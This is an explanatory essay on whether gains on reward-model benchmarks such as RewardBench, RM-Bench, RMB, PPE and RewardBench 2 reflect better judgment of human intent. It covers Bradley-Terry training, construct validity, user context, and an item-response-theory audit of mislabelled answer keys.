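# Do reward-model benchmark gains reflect better judgment of human intent?

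## Reward models and the benchmarks that score them

A reward model scores or ranks answers to a prompt. Developers of language models use it in place of a human reader. No one can write a formula for a good reply to an open question or pay people to read every reply that a training run produces. So developers collect a limited number of comparisons between answers, fit a reward model to them, and use the model to grade everything else. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method behind ChatGPT and Claude, works this way. The language model that the scores train or steer is called the *policy*.

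Errors in a reward model can carry over into what the policy learns, and training a whole policy just to test a reward model is expensive. Since 2024, researchers have therefore built benchmarks that test the reward model directly. A benchmark contains prompts with ready-made answers and a key that records which answer counts as better. Benchmark accuracy is the share of items on which the reward model ranks the marked answer first. Accuracy has climbed quickly, but whether this reflects better judgment of what people want depends on details of how the models and the tests work.

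### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on people's choices between answers. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) describes how a person sees a prompt and usually two answers, then picks one. The resulting record contains the prompt, the *chosen* answer and the *rejected* one. The developer then takes an existing language model and replaces its final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The model is then adjusted so that chosen answers get higher numbers than rejected ones.

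The link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a person picks the first answer over the second is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If two answers to a prompt score 2 and 1, the formula gives e² / (e² + e), or about 7.39 / 10.11, which is a 73% chance that the person prefers the first answer. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73% because only the gap matters; a gap of 3 gives 95%. The scale therefore has no natural zero. A 2 on one prompt and a 1 on another also don't establish which answer is better, because the training data contain only comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

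For each pair, the training procedure computes a loss, log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), and changes the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. The loss is 0.31 if the person picked the answer that scored 2, and 1.31 if they picked the one that scored 1, in which case the parameters change more. The person's reason for choosing an answer doesn't enter the calculation.

The feedback used to train reward models also now involves less human judgment. Skywork AI's Skywork-Reward-V2 series, eight open reward models, one of which led the field in 2025, learned mostly from machine imitations of human preferences. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained the models on 26 million of them, using only the Bradley-Terry objective. The first stage produced about a million pairs. Annotators with search engines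 and other tools checked a core set, and language models labelled more after seeing similar human-labelled examples. In the second stage, language models and the reward models from the first stage sorted through the remaining tens of millions of pairs, none of which had an original human label, with no human involvement.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The developer draws N answers to a prompt, scores each, and keeps the highest-scoring one.

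In policy-gradient training, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) updates the policy's parameters to make highly scored answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. The answers change over many rounds of this, so the reward model may end up scoring text quite unlike the pairs it was trained on.

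Direct preference optimization (DPO) cuts out the reinforcement-learning loop and trains the policy straight on chosen and rejected pairs. It needs no separate reward model, though a developer may still use one to select or label the pairs. A policy that comes out of DPO also contains a reward model of its own, with the implied score

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

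Here π is the probability that the trained policy assigns to the answer, π_ref is the probability that its starting model assigns, and β is a constant. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. Lambert and colleagues could therefore test DPO policies on the same benchmark as ordinary reward models.

The reward models described so far are *scalar*, meaning they output a number for each answer. Many papers call them discriminative. A *generative* reward model writes a judgment in words and then gives a verdict, either a grade for one answer or a choice among several. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *RMB* that a strong general-purpose model can do this from a description of the criteria. A written judgment takes more computation than a single number, but it gives readers a rationale to inspect.

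### How a benchmark item works

One item in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. Of the four answers provided, one correctly concludes "acute scalene" and the other three call the triangle obtuse. The reward model earns the point only if it scores the correct answer highest. If it scored the correct answer 2.1 and the wrong ones 2.3, 0.4 and −1.0, it would get no credit, even though it ranked the correct answer above two of the three wrong ones.

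Accuracy also ignores the margin between scores. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives three explanations of the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment. The first correctly says that it illustrates quantum superposition. The second wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", and the third makes the same mistake at greater length. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these scores imply that a person would choose the correct answer over the short wrong one just over 50% of the time, and over the long wrong one 46% of the time. The benchmark would mark the first comparison correct and the second incorrect.

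### Five benchmarks, 2024 to 2025

RewardBench came first, in March 2024. Reward models had previously been tested on leftover preference data, where accuracy topped out at 60 to 70% because the annotators disagreed with each other. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs with a checkable reason for the verdict, on which a good reward model could in principle reach 100%. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts with two answers each, mostly from existing test sets, and how the pair was made usually determines which answer counts as correct. In the chat section, a strong model's answer is paired with a weaker model's, or a highly rated answer with a poorly rated one. In the coding items, working code is paired with code that has a bug. The safety items mostly pair a refusal with a harmful reply, but 250 of the prompts only sound dangerous and deserve an answer. Guessing gives 50%. In a comparison that Liu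 and colleagues at Skywork published a year later, ArmoRM, the leader in the 2024 paper, scores 90.4 and INF-ORM, an older rival to Skywork's own models, scores 95.1, which left little room for improvement.

When a benchmark pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, a reward model could choose correctly just by recognising how the strong model writes. RM-Bench (Liu et al., October 2024) removes most of that cue by having one model, GPT-4o, write nearly all the answers, right and wrong. Some wrong answers contain planted factual errors. Others are GPT-4o's own mistakes on maths and coding problems, collected by sampling it repeatedly until one answer passed an automatic check and one failed. GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Each of the 1,327 prompts, again taken from existing test sets, therefore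 has three right and three wrong answers, which make nine pairs.

RMB, from the same month, uses prompts from real users, most of them taken from WildChat, a corpus of conversations between people and chatbots. Fourteen models of widely varying ability wrote the answers. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features that a good answer should have, then graded each answer on a five-point scale. These grades are the benchmark's answer key. Zhou and colleagues built more than 18,000 pairs of answers with different grades, leaving out pairs with a gap of 2.5 or more as too easy. They also built lists, each with one winner and at least two lower-graded answers. A reward model passes a list only if it ranks the winner above all the other answers.

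Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) presented Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), also from October 2024, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They chose not to use AI judges or expert annotators for the answer key. One part of PPE has 16,038 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The votes of 6,120 people are the answer key for this part. The other part has 2,555 prompts from established tests of general knowledge, science, maths, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from a single model, and the original test's checker decides which are correct. This format imitates best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model compares similar answers from the same source.

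A team that included some of RewardBench's creators released RewardBench 2 in 2025. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from WildChat users, and Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. This matters because a reward model may have been trained on older prompts. In all but one domain, each item has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

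The number of answers per item greatly affects scores. A scalar reward model passes a four-answer item only if it ranks the right answer above all three wrong ones, so its four-way accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy on the pairs within the same items. On RMB, which includes both pairs and lists, GPT-4o got 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs right and 63.9% of the lists. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports a similar gap for the more recent CompassJudger-2-7B, a small generative reward model that scored 81.8 on RMB's pairs and 69.6 on its lists.

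A score in the eighties on RewardBench 2 can be a better result than one in the nineties on RewardBench. The older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scores 93.1 on RewardBench and 71.8 on RewardBench 2. The new items must also be harder, because the switch from pairs to four-answer items can't explain the whole drop. A model that misses 6.9% of pairs would miss at most three times that share of equally hard four-answer items, which would leave it at about 79.

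### The six domains of RewardBench 2

The table sets out the six domains, with the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the comparison by Malik and colleagues.

| Domain | Items | What the right answer does | Where the key comes from | Skywork score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models judge separately and must agree | 84.6 |
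| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checks the constraint | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that a model should not carry out | GPT-4o applies rubrics, then people check | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Responds to the prompt as written | Wrong answers respond to an altered prompt | 98.4 |
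| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several valid answers | The makers wrote and checked the items by hand | 81.2 |

Ties has its own scoring rule. The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a reward model should reward them about equally. Part of the score depends on whether the model ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

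The headline figure, 84.1, is the plain average of the six domain scores (84.6, 66.3, 77.6, 96.7, 98.4 and 81.2). Because this average ignores domain size, one item in precise instruction following counts about three times as much as one in Focus. Weighting by items would raise the same model's score to 88.7, since its best results are in two of the largest domains. Neither weighting is wrong, but a single average can hide that this model fails a third of the items on following exact instructions.

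### The leading scores in late 2026

The 84.1 remains competitive. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) reported slightly higher scores with a generative reward model. It gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight language model, a library of rubrics, checklists and checking tools to use before each verdict. The model's RewardBench 2 average rose from 81.1 to 85.0, and to 86.0 when the library also included material specific to each item, such as reference answers or a checker's output. The 86.0 comes from an easier test, because most benchmark runs supply only the prompt and the answers.

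A one-point lead on this benchmark means little, because the standard error of an average near 84 is roughly 1.1 points, assuming the items are a random sample of the prompts they represent and Ties counts as ordinary accuracy. Published averages also may not cover the same items. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the Ties domain and sets aside 500 other items for development, leaving 1,263 for testing. *VERA* (2026) bases its Ties score on plain selections and leaves out the margins, so an average that includes this score is not comparable with the published ones.

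*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports RM-Bench scores of 92.8 for the Skywork model and 96.0 for a version trained on the 40-million-pair set. A sibling model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, has the highest RMB and PPE scores in a September comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), with 81.2 on RMB's pairs, 75.1 on PPE's correctness items and 70.6 on PPE's human votes. The comparison omits the Llama-based model. The human-vote score is lower than the other two, but individual votes are noisy, so nobody should expect a perfect score there. These scores are also not the limits of what current AI can do, since the closed models in the main comparisons by Chen and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2024.

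### The inference under test

A developer who sees a reward model go from 72 to 84 on RewardBench 2, and concludes that it will produce a language model that better serves what people want, is relying on three premises:

1. The key marks what people intend. On each item, the answer that counts as better is the one that people who write such prompts would want, whether the verdict came from a vote, a unit test or GPT-4.
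2. A higher score means better judgment of what people intend, and the improvement extends beyond the test items to other prompts, other kinds of answer and other people.
3. Better judgment yields a better policy. Frick and colleagues call this the "ultimate test" of a reward model, since in principle only the quality of the resulting language model matters.

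## What "judging human intent" could mean, and what would count as measuring it

The argument that a higher score means a better policy depends on the phrase "what people intend", which can mean at least five things. These often coincide, as when the correct answer to a maths question is also the one the user wanted, the one most readers would pick and the one worth training on. But the benchmarks' answer keys don't all record the same thing, so a reward model could improve on one without improving on the others.

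### Five candidate constructs

A *construct* is the quality a test's makers want to measure, which nobody can observe directly. For a reward-model benchmark there are five plausible candidates:

1. **Intended meaning.** The reward model prefers the answer that does what the person who typed the prompt wanted, including whatever the wording left out.
2. **Majority choice.** It prefers the answer that most annotators would pick.
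3. **Correctness.** It prefers the answer that passes a check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known result.
4. **Reflective endorsement.** It prefers the answer that the user would still favour after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over.
5. **Training value.** Its scores produce a better policy when a developer trains on them.

The table matches each benchmark's key to the nearest candidate.

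| Benchmark | Nearest construct | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Correctness, above all in code | In many chat pairs, the stronger model's answer simply counts as better |
| RM-Bench | Correctness | The key has no verdict on two answers that are both right |
| RMB | Intended meaning | GPT-4, not the user, decides what a good answer needs |
| PPE, human votes | Majority choice | Each pair has one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt |
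| PPE, correctness | Correctness | The makers assume that experts always prefer correct answers |
| RewardBench 2 | Correctness in Factuality and Math, intended meaning in Focus and precise instruction following | In Safety, the right answer refuses what the user asked for |

The PPE votes come from Chatbot Arena visitors, who know what they wanted, so a single vote is fairly good evidence of intended meaning. But the reward model is given only the prompt and the answers, so the best it can do across many votes is predict what the typical visitor would choose.

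Malik and colleagues preferred correctness for RewardBench 2 because keys built from human or model preferences make someone's subjective taste part of the target. That's a reasonable choice, but it moves the benchmark away from questions where people want different things. No key in the table records reflective endorsement, which would require going back to users after they had checked or used the answer. None records training value either, since that isn't a property of a single item.

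### One question, two users

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "Is coffee good for you?" to show how much a prompt can leave out. Suppose answer A lists benefits such as antioxidants and alertness, while answer B warns that caffeine can raise blood pressure and suggests a limit. Both are accurate. One person asking is healthy and another has hypertension, but neither mentions their health.

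By intended meaning, A is better for the healthy user and B for the user with hypertension. By majority choice, the same answer is better for both users, probably A, because most annotators will picture someone healthy. Correctness favours neither answer. Reflective endorsement differs from intended meaning if the user with hypertension doesn't know that caffeine matters. She may want quick reassurance, so she may prefer A when she reads it but wish she had got B once her doctor explains. Training value might also favour neither answer, because the developer may get the best policy by rewarding a third answer that asks about blood pressure first.

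Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, put the problem into symbols. They attach utility to an intent rather than to a prompt, so u(i, y) is how well answer y serves someone with intent i. A person with that intent prefers the first answer to the second with the Bradley-Terry probability for the gap between the two utilities. Since a prompt only narrows down the intents behind it, the value of an answer to a prompt is an average over those intents:

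$$u(x,y) = \sum_i p(i \mid x)\, u(i,y)$$

Suppose, for example, that 80% of the people who ask about coffee are healthy, and for them A is better by 1 unit of utility. The other 20% have hypertension, and for them B is better by 5. Healthy users pick A 73% of the time and users with hypertension pick it less than 1% of the time, so A gets about 59% of the votes. But A's average advantage in utility is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so B is the better answer overall. A reward model that predicted the majority perfectly would choose A. Pitis and colleagues note that ordinary Bradley-Terry training has this weakness because it combines people's hidden contexts by a voting rule, which can serve a minority badly.

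They also split a reward model's error into two parts. Let c be the user's real context and ĉ the one the reward model assumes. Write Δ for the true gap in utility between two answers and Δ̂ for the reward model's estimate of it. Then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the error that would remain if the model knew the context, and the second is the error added by guessing the context wrongly. "Judging intent" therefore involves both working out who is asking and judging the answers for that person. A developer can't tell from a low benchmark score which of these skills the model is weak in.

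### What context does to verdicts

Questions like the one about coffee are common. Malaviya and colleagues took 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models, including 2,500 from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o labelled 76% of the queries open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete, with some receiving more than one label. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of the queries needed more context. The models supplied that context by writing about nine follow-up questions per query, such as whether the user has hypertension, along with answers.

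The team then compared three pairs of language models. In the baseline, neither the evaluators nor the models that wrote the answers were given any context. In one variant, only the evaluators were given it, and in another, both were. The evaluators included five language models as well as people. For each pair and condition, people evaluated 100 examples, with three people assigned to each example.

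Context raised agreement between evaluators by roughly 3 to 10 points. The increase was statistically significant in all six comparisons with language-model judges but in only one of the six with human judges, which used far fewer examples. Human agreement without context was low, at 66 to 71%, which is about the 67% that would result if three judges split two to one every time. Evaluators who had context also cited style, tone or length as reasons for their choices 5 to 7 points less often.

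Adding context could also reverse rankings. Without context, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When evaluators and models both had context, people preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. However, the answers also changed between those conditions, because the models could tailor them to the context. Reward-model benchmarks use fixed answers, so the condition in which only the evaluators saw context is a closer parallel. In that condition, the leader changed in all three model pairs when language models judged, though one pair started almost level, and in none when people judged. So the evidence that context reverses verdicts on fixed answers is good for AI judges but weak for people. This is still a problem for the benchmarks, because AI judges produced RMB's answer key and part of RewardBench 2's.

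Pitis and colleagues tested reward models directly, on prompts that each come with two answers and two contexts. Each answer is the better one in one of the contexts. For example, one prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The answer about vitamins and history is better for a student in a nutrition class, and the one about sales is better for a student preparing for a business competition. Without context, every model scored about 50%, because each answer is correct half the time. UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, reached 88% when given a sentence stating what mattered, and 77% when it had to infer this from a description of the user's situation. People scored 97% and 95% on small samples. GPT-4 Turbo generated the items, which were designed to be clear-cut, so real requests are probably harder.

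Reward models can also ignore context that should reverse their judgments. When Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to rate bad answers higher, UltraRM still sided with the original human preference on 72% of Chatbot Arena pairs. Training helps. A smaller reward model they trained on similar items scored 98.5% and 96% on the two versions of their own test.

On RewardBench, by contrast, context made little difference. UltraRM rose from 71.5% to 73.7%, and GPT-4 Turbo stayed at about 82%. This fits the benchmark's design. Frick and colleagues, among others, describe pairs in which one answer contains a bug or misses the instruction, which makes it worse for nearly everyone. A reward model can therefore do well on RewardBench without information about who is asking.

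Newer benchmarks target this gap. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) gives reward models a description of the user's values and preferred style. The best accuracy was 75%, on pairs selected so that the right context always identifies the preferred answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) attributes the gap to the main benchmarks' reliance on general standards such as correctness and helpfulness, which leave out preferences that vary between users.

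### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with qualities such as anxiety and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain how to validate a test when no single outcome or set of tasks fully defines the quality it is meant to measure. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they failed an exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but it doesn't establish that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because ambitious students might sweat too. The researcher also needs findings that fit anxiety but not ambition, such as scores that correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the student is but not with the student's career aims.

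*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick insists that validity is a property of the interpretation, not of the test. The same RewardBench 2 score could therefore be a valid measure of correctness and a poor one of intended meaning. Messick describes two ways an interpretation can fail. The test may leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or scores may depend on something outside it, such as familiarity with the material (construct-irrelevant variance). He thinks every test has both problems to some extent.

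*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) argues that more ambitious claims need more support. For example, we need little beyond a correct count to claim that a reward model agrees with 70% of a particular set of Chatbot Arena votes, but we need much more evidence to claim that it understands what people want better than the previous model did.

### What the evidence would look like

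One kind of evidence concerns *content*, meaning whether the items cover the construct. A test of intended meaning should include the vague and personal requests that users really send, in roughly their real proportions. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) counts 757 maths or programming problems and 129 chat prompts among RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts. That mix suits a test of correctness but is unbalanced for a test of intended meaning, given how many of the queries in Malaviya and colleagues' sample were open-ended or subjective. Benchmark makers have a good reason to avoid such prompts, because an item needs an answer that counts as better, but avoiding them means that the requests on which intent is hardest to judge are the most likely to be missing.

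*Response-process* evidence concerns how the test-taker arrives at an answer. Psychologists sometimes collect it by having people think aloud. A generative reward model writes out its reasons, but these may not be what produced the verdict, so it's useful to change the input and see whether the verdict changes. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) does this with reward models that receive examples of a user's past choices. It swaps "chosen" and "rejected" in some of the examples, leaves the prompt and both answers the same, and keeps only the versions in which every user who fits the new history would want the other answer. If the verdict doesn't flip, the reward model isn't using the history as it should. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) instead examines models' internal representations, using six tasks that each cover one dimension of preference, and finds that reward models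 often struggle to capture several dimensions.

Evidence can also come from comparing tests with each other. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that two measures of the same quality should agree even when their methods differ (*convergent* evidence), and should agree less with measures of other qualities (*discriminant* evidence). Their classic example of a test that fails this standard is one of "social intelligence" that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so the results gave no sign that social intelligence was a separate quality.

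For reward models, convergent evidence would be two benchmarks of intended meaning, one with an answer key from users and one with a key from trained annotators, that rank the same models in nearly the same order. Discriminant evidence would show that this order differs from the order on plain maths problems, and that crude rules score badly. PPE (Frick et al.) provides a little discriminant evidence. Its "naive verbosity" baseline, which favours longer answers, averaged 46% on the correctness pairs, just under chance. A general preference for length therefore doesn't explain high scores on those pairs, but greater factual knowledge still could. That would be a problem if the benchmark is meant to measure judgment of intended meaning, though not if it is meant to measure correctness.

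*Predictive* evidence shows that the score forecasts a later outcome, which for a reward-model benchmark is the quality of the policy trained with the reward model. Researchers would train several policies that differ only in their reward model and check whether the higher-scoring reward models produced better policies. Messick also wants evidence that a score means the same thing across tasks and populations, which psychometricians call measurement invariance. All of these checks assume there is something stable to measure, which may not be true when annotators have no settled preference.

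### How AI benchmarks fare in general

Such evidence is patchy across the field. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark, selected from 46,114 papers, mostly from 2020 to 2024, at six leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts answered 21 questions about each of the 445. Most papers, 78%, defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers single out alignment benchmarks, which often target disputed qualities such as "harmlessness". Just over half the papers, 53%, offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers' own agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the percentages are approximate, though the 16% is low enough that the imprecision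 hardly matters.

That review covers what benchmark makers wrote, while Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, analyzed benchmark scores. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers meant it to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They set aside eight benchmarks whose scores varied too little or depended too much on output format. Then they applied Campbell and Fiske's logic. If the labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

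Capability benchmarks with different labels agreed about as well as those with the same label, except in summarization. But safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, and many pairs showed no agreement at all.

Desai and colleagues also checked individual items with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's properties together. In the version they used, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

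$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

For each pair of benchmarks, they gave every language model either one ability score for both or a separate score for each, and compared how well the two versions predicted held-out results. They measured this by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate scores improved the AUC by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The method can find a real difference, because the improvement was 0.062 for benchmarks of refusal paired with benchmarks of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

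A benchmark's scoring format also mattered, sometimes more than the concept it tests. When Desai and colleagues divided benchmarks into those graded by a language model and all the rest, a shared format strongly predicted similar rankings, but a shared concept didn't. When they used three formats instead, a shared concept also predicted similar rankings, about half as strongly as a shared format.

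One of their examples is BBQ, a well-known test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A language model could pick John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

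These benchmarks test language models, not reward models, and some of the pattern may have ordinary explanations. Desai and colleagues didn't adjust for general ability, so capability benchmarks may agree because a model that is good at one thing is usually good at most things. "Safety" may also have several parts that needn't correlate. The effect of format is the most worrying finding for comparisons of reward models. If RMB and the Factuality domain of RewardBench 2 rank reward models alike, one reason could be that language models supplied the answer keys for both.

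### The objection that only usefulness matters

A developer might not care what a benchmark measures, as long as it picks out the reward models that train good policies. Frick and colleagues say the ultimate test of a reward model is the policy it produces. Cronbach and Meehl grant the general principle: an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something the employer does care about. They quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who thought it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond the outcome used to check it.

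The objection seems right for a developer with one policy, one training method and a trusted way to grade the result. They can check whether the benchmark predicts success in that setup without deciding whether it measures judgment of human intent.

But few developers keep the same setup for long, and a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy and training method it is used with. Malik and colleagues found that performance in RLHF can drop significantly when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, so the best-scoring reward model may be a poor choice for a given policy. A correlation found in one setup may not hold in another. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about counsellors, who have to forecast how people will behave in situations that no one has studied. To do this, a counsellor has to know something about anxiety in general, beyond one test's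 correlation with sweaty palms.

The objection also assumes that someone can tell when a policy is good, but sometimes, as Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "the criterion is no more valid than the test". Frick and colleagues had people vote on the trained policies in Chatbot Arena, which makes majority choice the standard again. Grading the policies with unit tests would make correctness the standard again. If voters like the cheerful answer about coffee, a reward model that encourages cheerful answers will look useful, regardless of how those answers affect users with hypertension.

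An imperfect criterion can still be a starting point for validating a measure. People first trusted Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its scores matched teachers' opinions of their pupils. By the 1950s, when a child scored 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists believed the test and looked for what had misled the teachers. Reward-model benchmarks could likewise come to be trusted over votes, but Binet's test had decades of other evidence behind it by the 1950s.

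Even a convincing measure of a reward model's judgment wouldn't show that its scores are suitable for a particular use, such as training a policy. Kane argues that validating what a score means doesn't validate what people do with it, and Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, complains that testing experts have held back their field by calling both "validity". A reward model could rank answers about coffee correctly for every kind of user and still train a poor policy, for instance if its scores for good and bad answers were so close that the policy had little to learn from.

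## Whether the benchmarks' answer keys are right

An answer key can be wrong even by the standard its makers chose. If it marks the buggier of two programs as better, a reward model with worse judgment may gain a point that one with good judgment loses. Benchmark makers rarely revise keys after release, and later benchmarks often copy items from earlier ones, so an error can spread and last for years.

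In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for such errors by analysing the answers that 114 models gave to 20,986 items. The models, six of which are reward models, date from 2023 to 2026 and range from a tiny open model to the strongest commercial systems. The items come from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 (which Land helped to build), RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs from hard knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding tests. For comparison, the audit also includes multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and from two maths tests, MATH and GSM8K. It does not cover RMB or PPE.

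### Four numbers for each item

The version of item response theory that Desai and colleagues used gives each item one number, its difficulty. Land and Bikel's version gives it four. The probability that a model of ability θ picks the answer in the key is

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Ability is on a scale where the average model in the panel is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The four item parameters are:

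- **Difficulty (b)** is the ability at which P is halfway between its lowest and highest values.
- **Discrimination (a)** is how sharply P changes around that point.
- **The floor (c)** is the probability for a very weak model. With two answers it is usually near 50%, but it can be lower if a wrong answer is tempting.
- **The ceiling (d)** is the probability for an arbitrarily strong model.

The table shows how often models of four abilities would match the key on some invented two-answer items, all with a floor of 50%.

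| Item | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (a = 2, b = 0, d = 1) | 56% | 75% | 94% | 99% |
| Harder (b = 1) | 51% | 56% | 75% | 94% |
| Less discriminating (a = 0.5) | 69% | 75% | 81% | 87% |
| Wrong key (a = 2, b = 0, d = 0) | 44% | 25% | 6% | 1% |

Weak models are close to guessing on both hard items and items with a wrong key, so their results don't separate the two. The best models start to find the right answer on both, which makes them agree with the key more often on hard items and less often on items where the key is wrong.

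### How the audit flags an item

Land and Bikel first dropped 1,822 items that couldn't help, mostly because every generative model gave the same answer. They then estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items on which better models tended to do better. Holding those abilities fixed, they fitted each of the remaining 19,164 items twice, once with the ceiling set to 1 and once with it set to 0, and let the other three parameters vary freely both times.

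The indicator compares how well the two curves explain the actual answers:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d = 0) - \ell(d = 1)$$

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, which is higher when the curve gives the observed answers a higher probability. The audit flags an item when Δℓ is positive, which means the falling curve fits better.

Suppose the two weaker models in the table match the key on an item and the two stronger ones don't. The ordinary curve gives this pattern a probability of 0.56 × 0.75 × 0.06 × 0.01, or about 0.0002 without rounding the factors. The wrong-key curve gives it 0.44 × 0.25 × 0.94 × 0.99, or about 0.10. The pattern is therefore roughly 450 times as likely under the wrong-key curve, which gives a Δℓ of 1.5. Real values are much smaller, because the free parameters let both curves fit the data more closely. A JavaScript item with an incorrect key, one of the clearest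 cases in the audit, has a Δℓ of 0.385.

Estimating the ceiling directly and looking for low values would be simpler, but it can miss wrong keys because an ordinary fit can settle on a poor solution. For one RewardBench 2 item with a wrong key, the fit put the ceiling at 0.73, which is only mildly suspicious, while the forced comparison flagged the item.

To check the flags, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read the arguments that strong models gave for and against each key and label the item correct, mislabelled or subjective. Excluding subjective items, it classed 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as mislabelled. Ranking items by how many models disagreed with the key gave 73.5%, and counting only the ten strongest models gave 91.5%, so disagreement from strong models accounts for most of the flags' accuracy.

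The flags are less reliable further down the list. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. That 3% is about 550 items, so the audit also misses many bad items.

### Where the flags fall

| Benchmark | Part | Flagged items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Chat, hard pairs | 112 | 32% |
| RM-Bench | Chat, easy pairs | 43 | 15% |
| RM-Bench | Code, hard pairs | 69 | 12% |
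| RM-Bench | Math, hard pairs | 35 | 3% |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise instruction following | 23 | 21% |
| RewardBench 2 | Focus | 42 | 10% |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality | 37 | 10% |
| RewardBench 2 | Math | 13 | 9% |
| RewardBench 2 | Safety | 24 | 7% |
| RewardBench | Chat | 26 | 13% |
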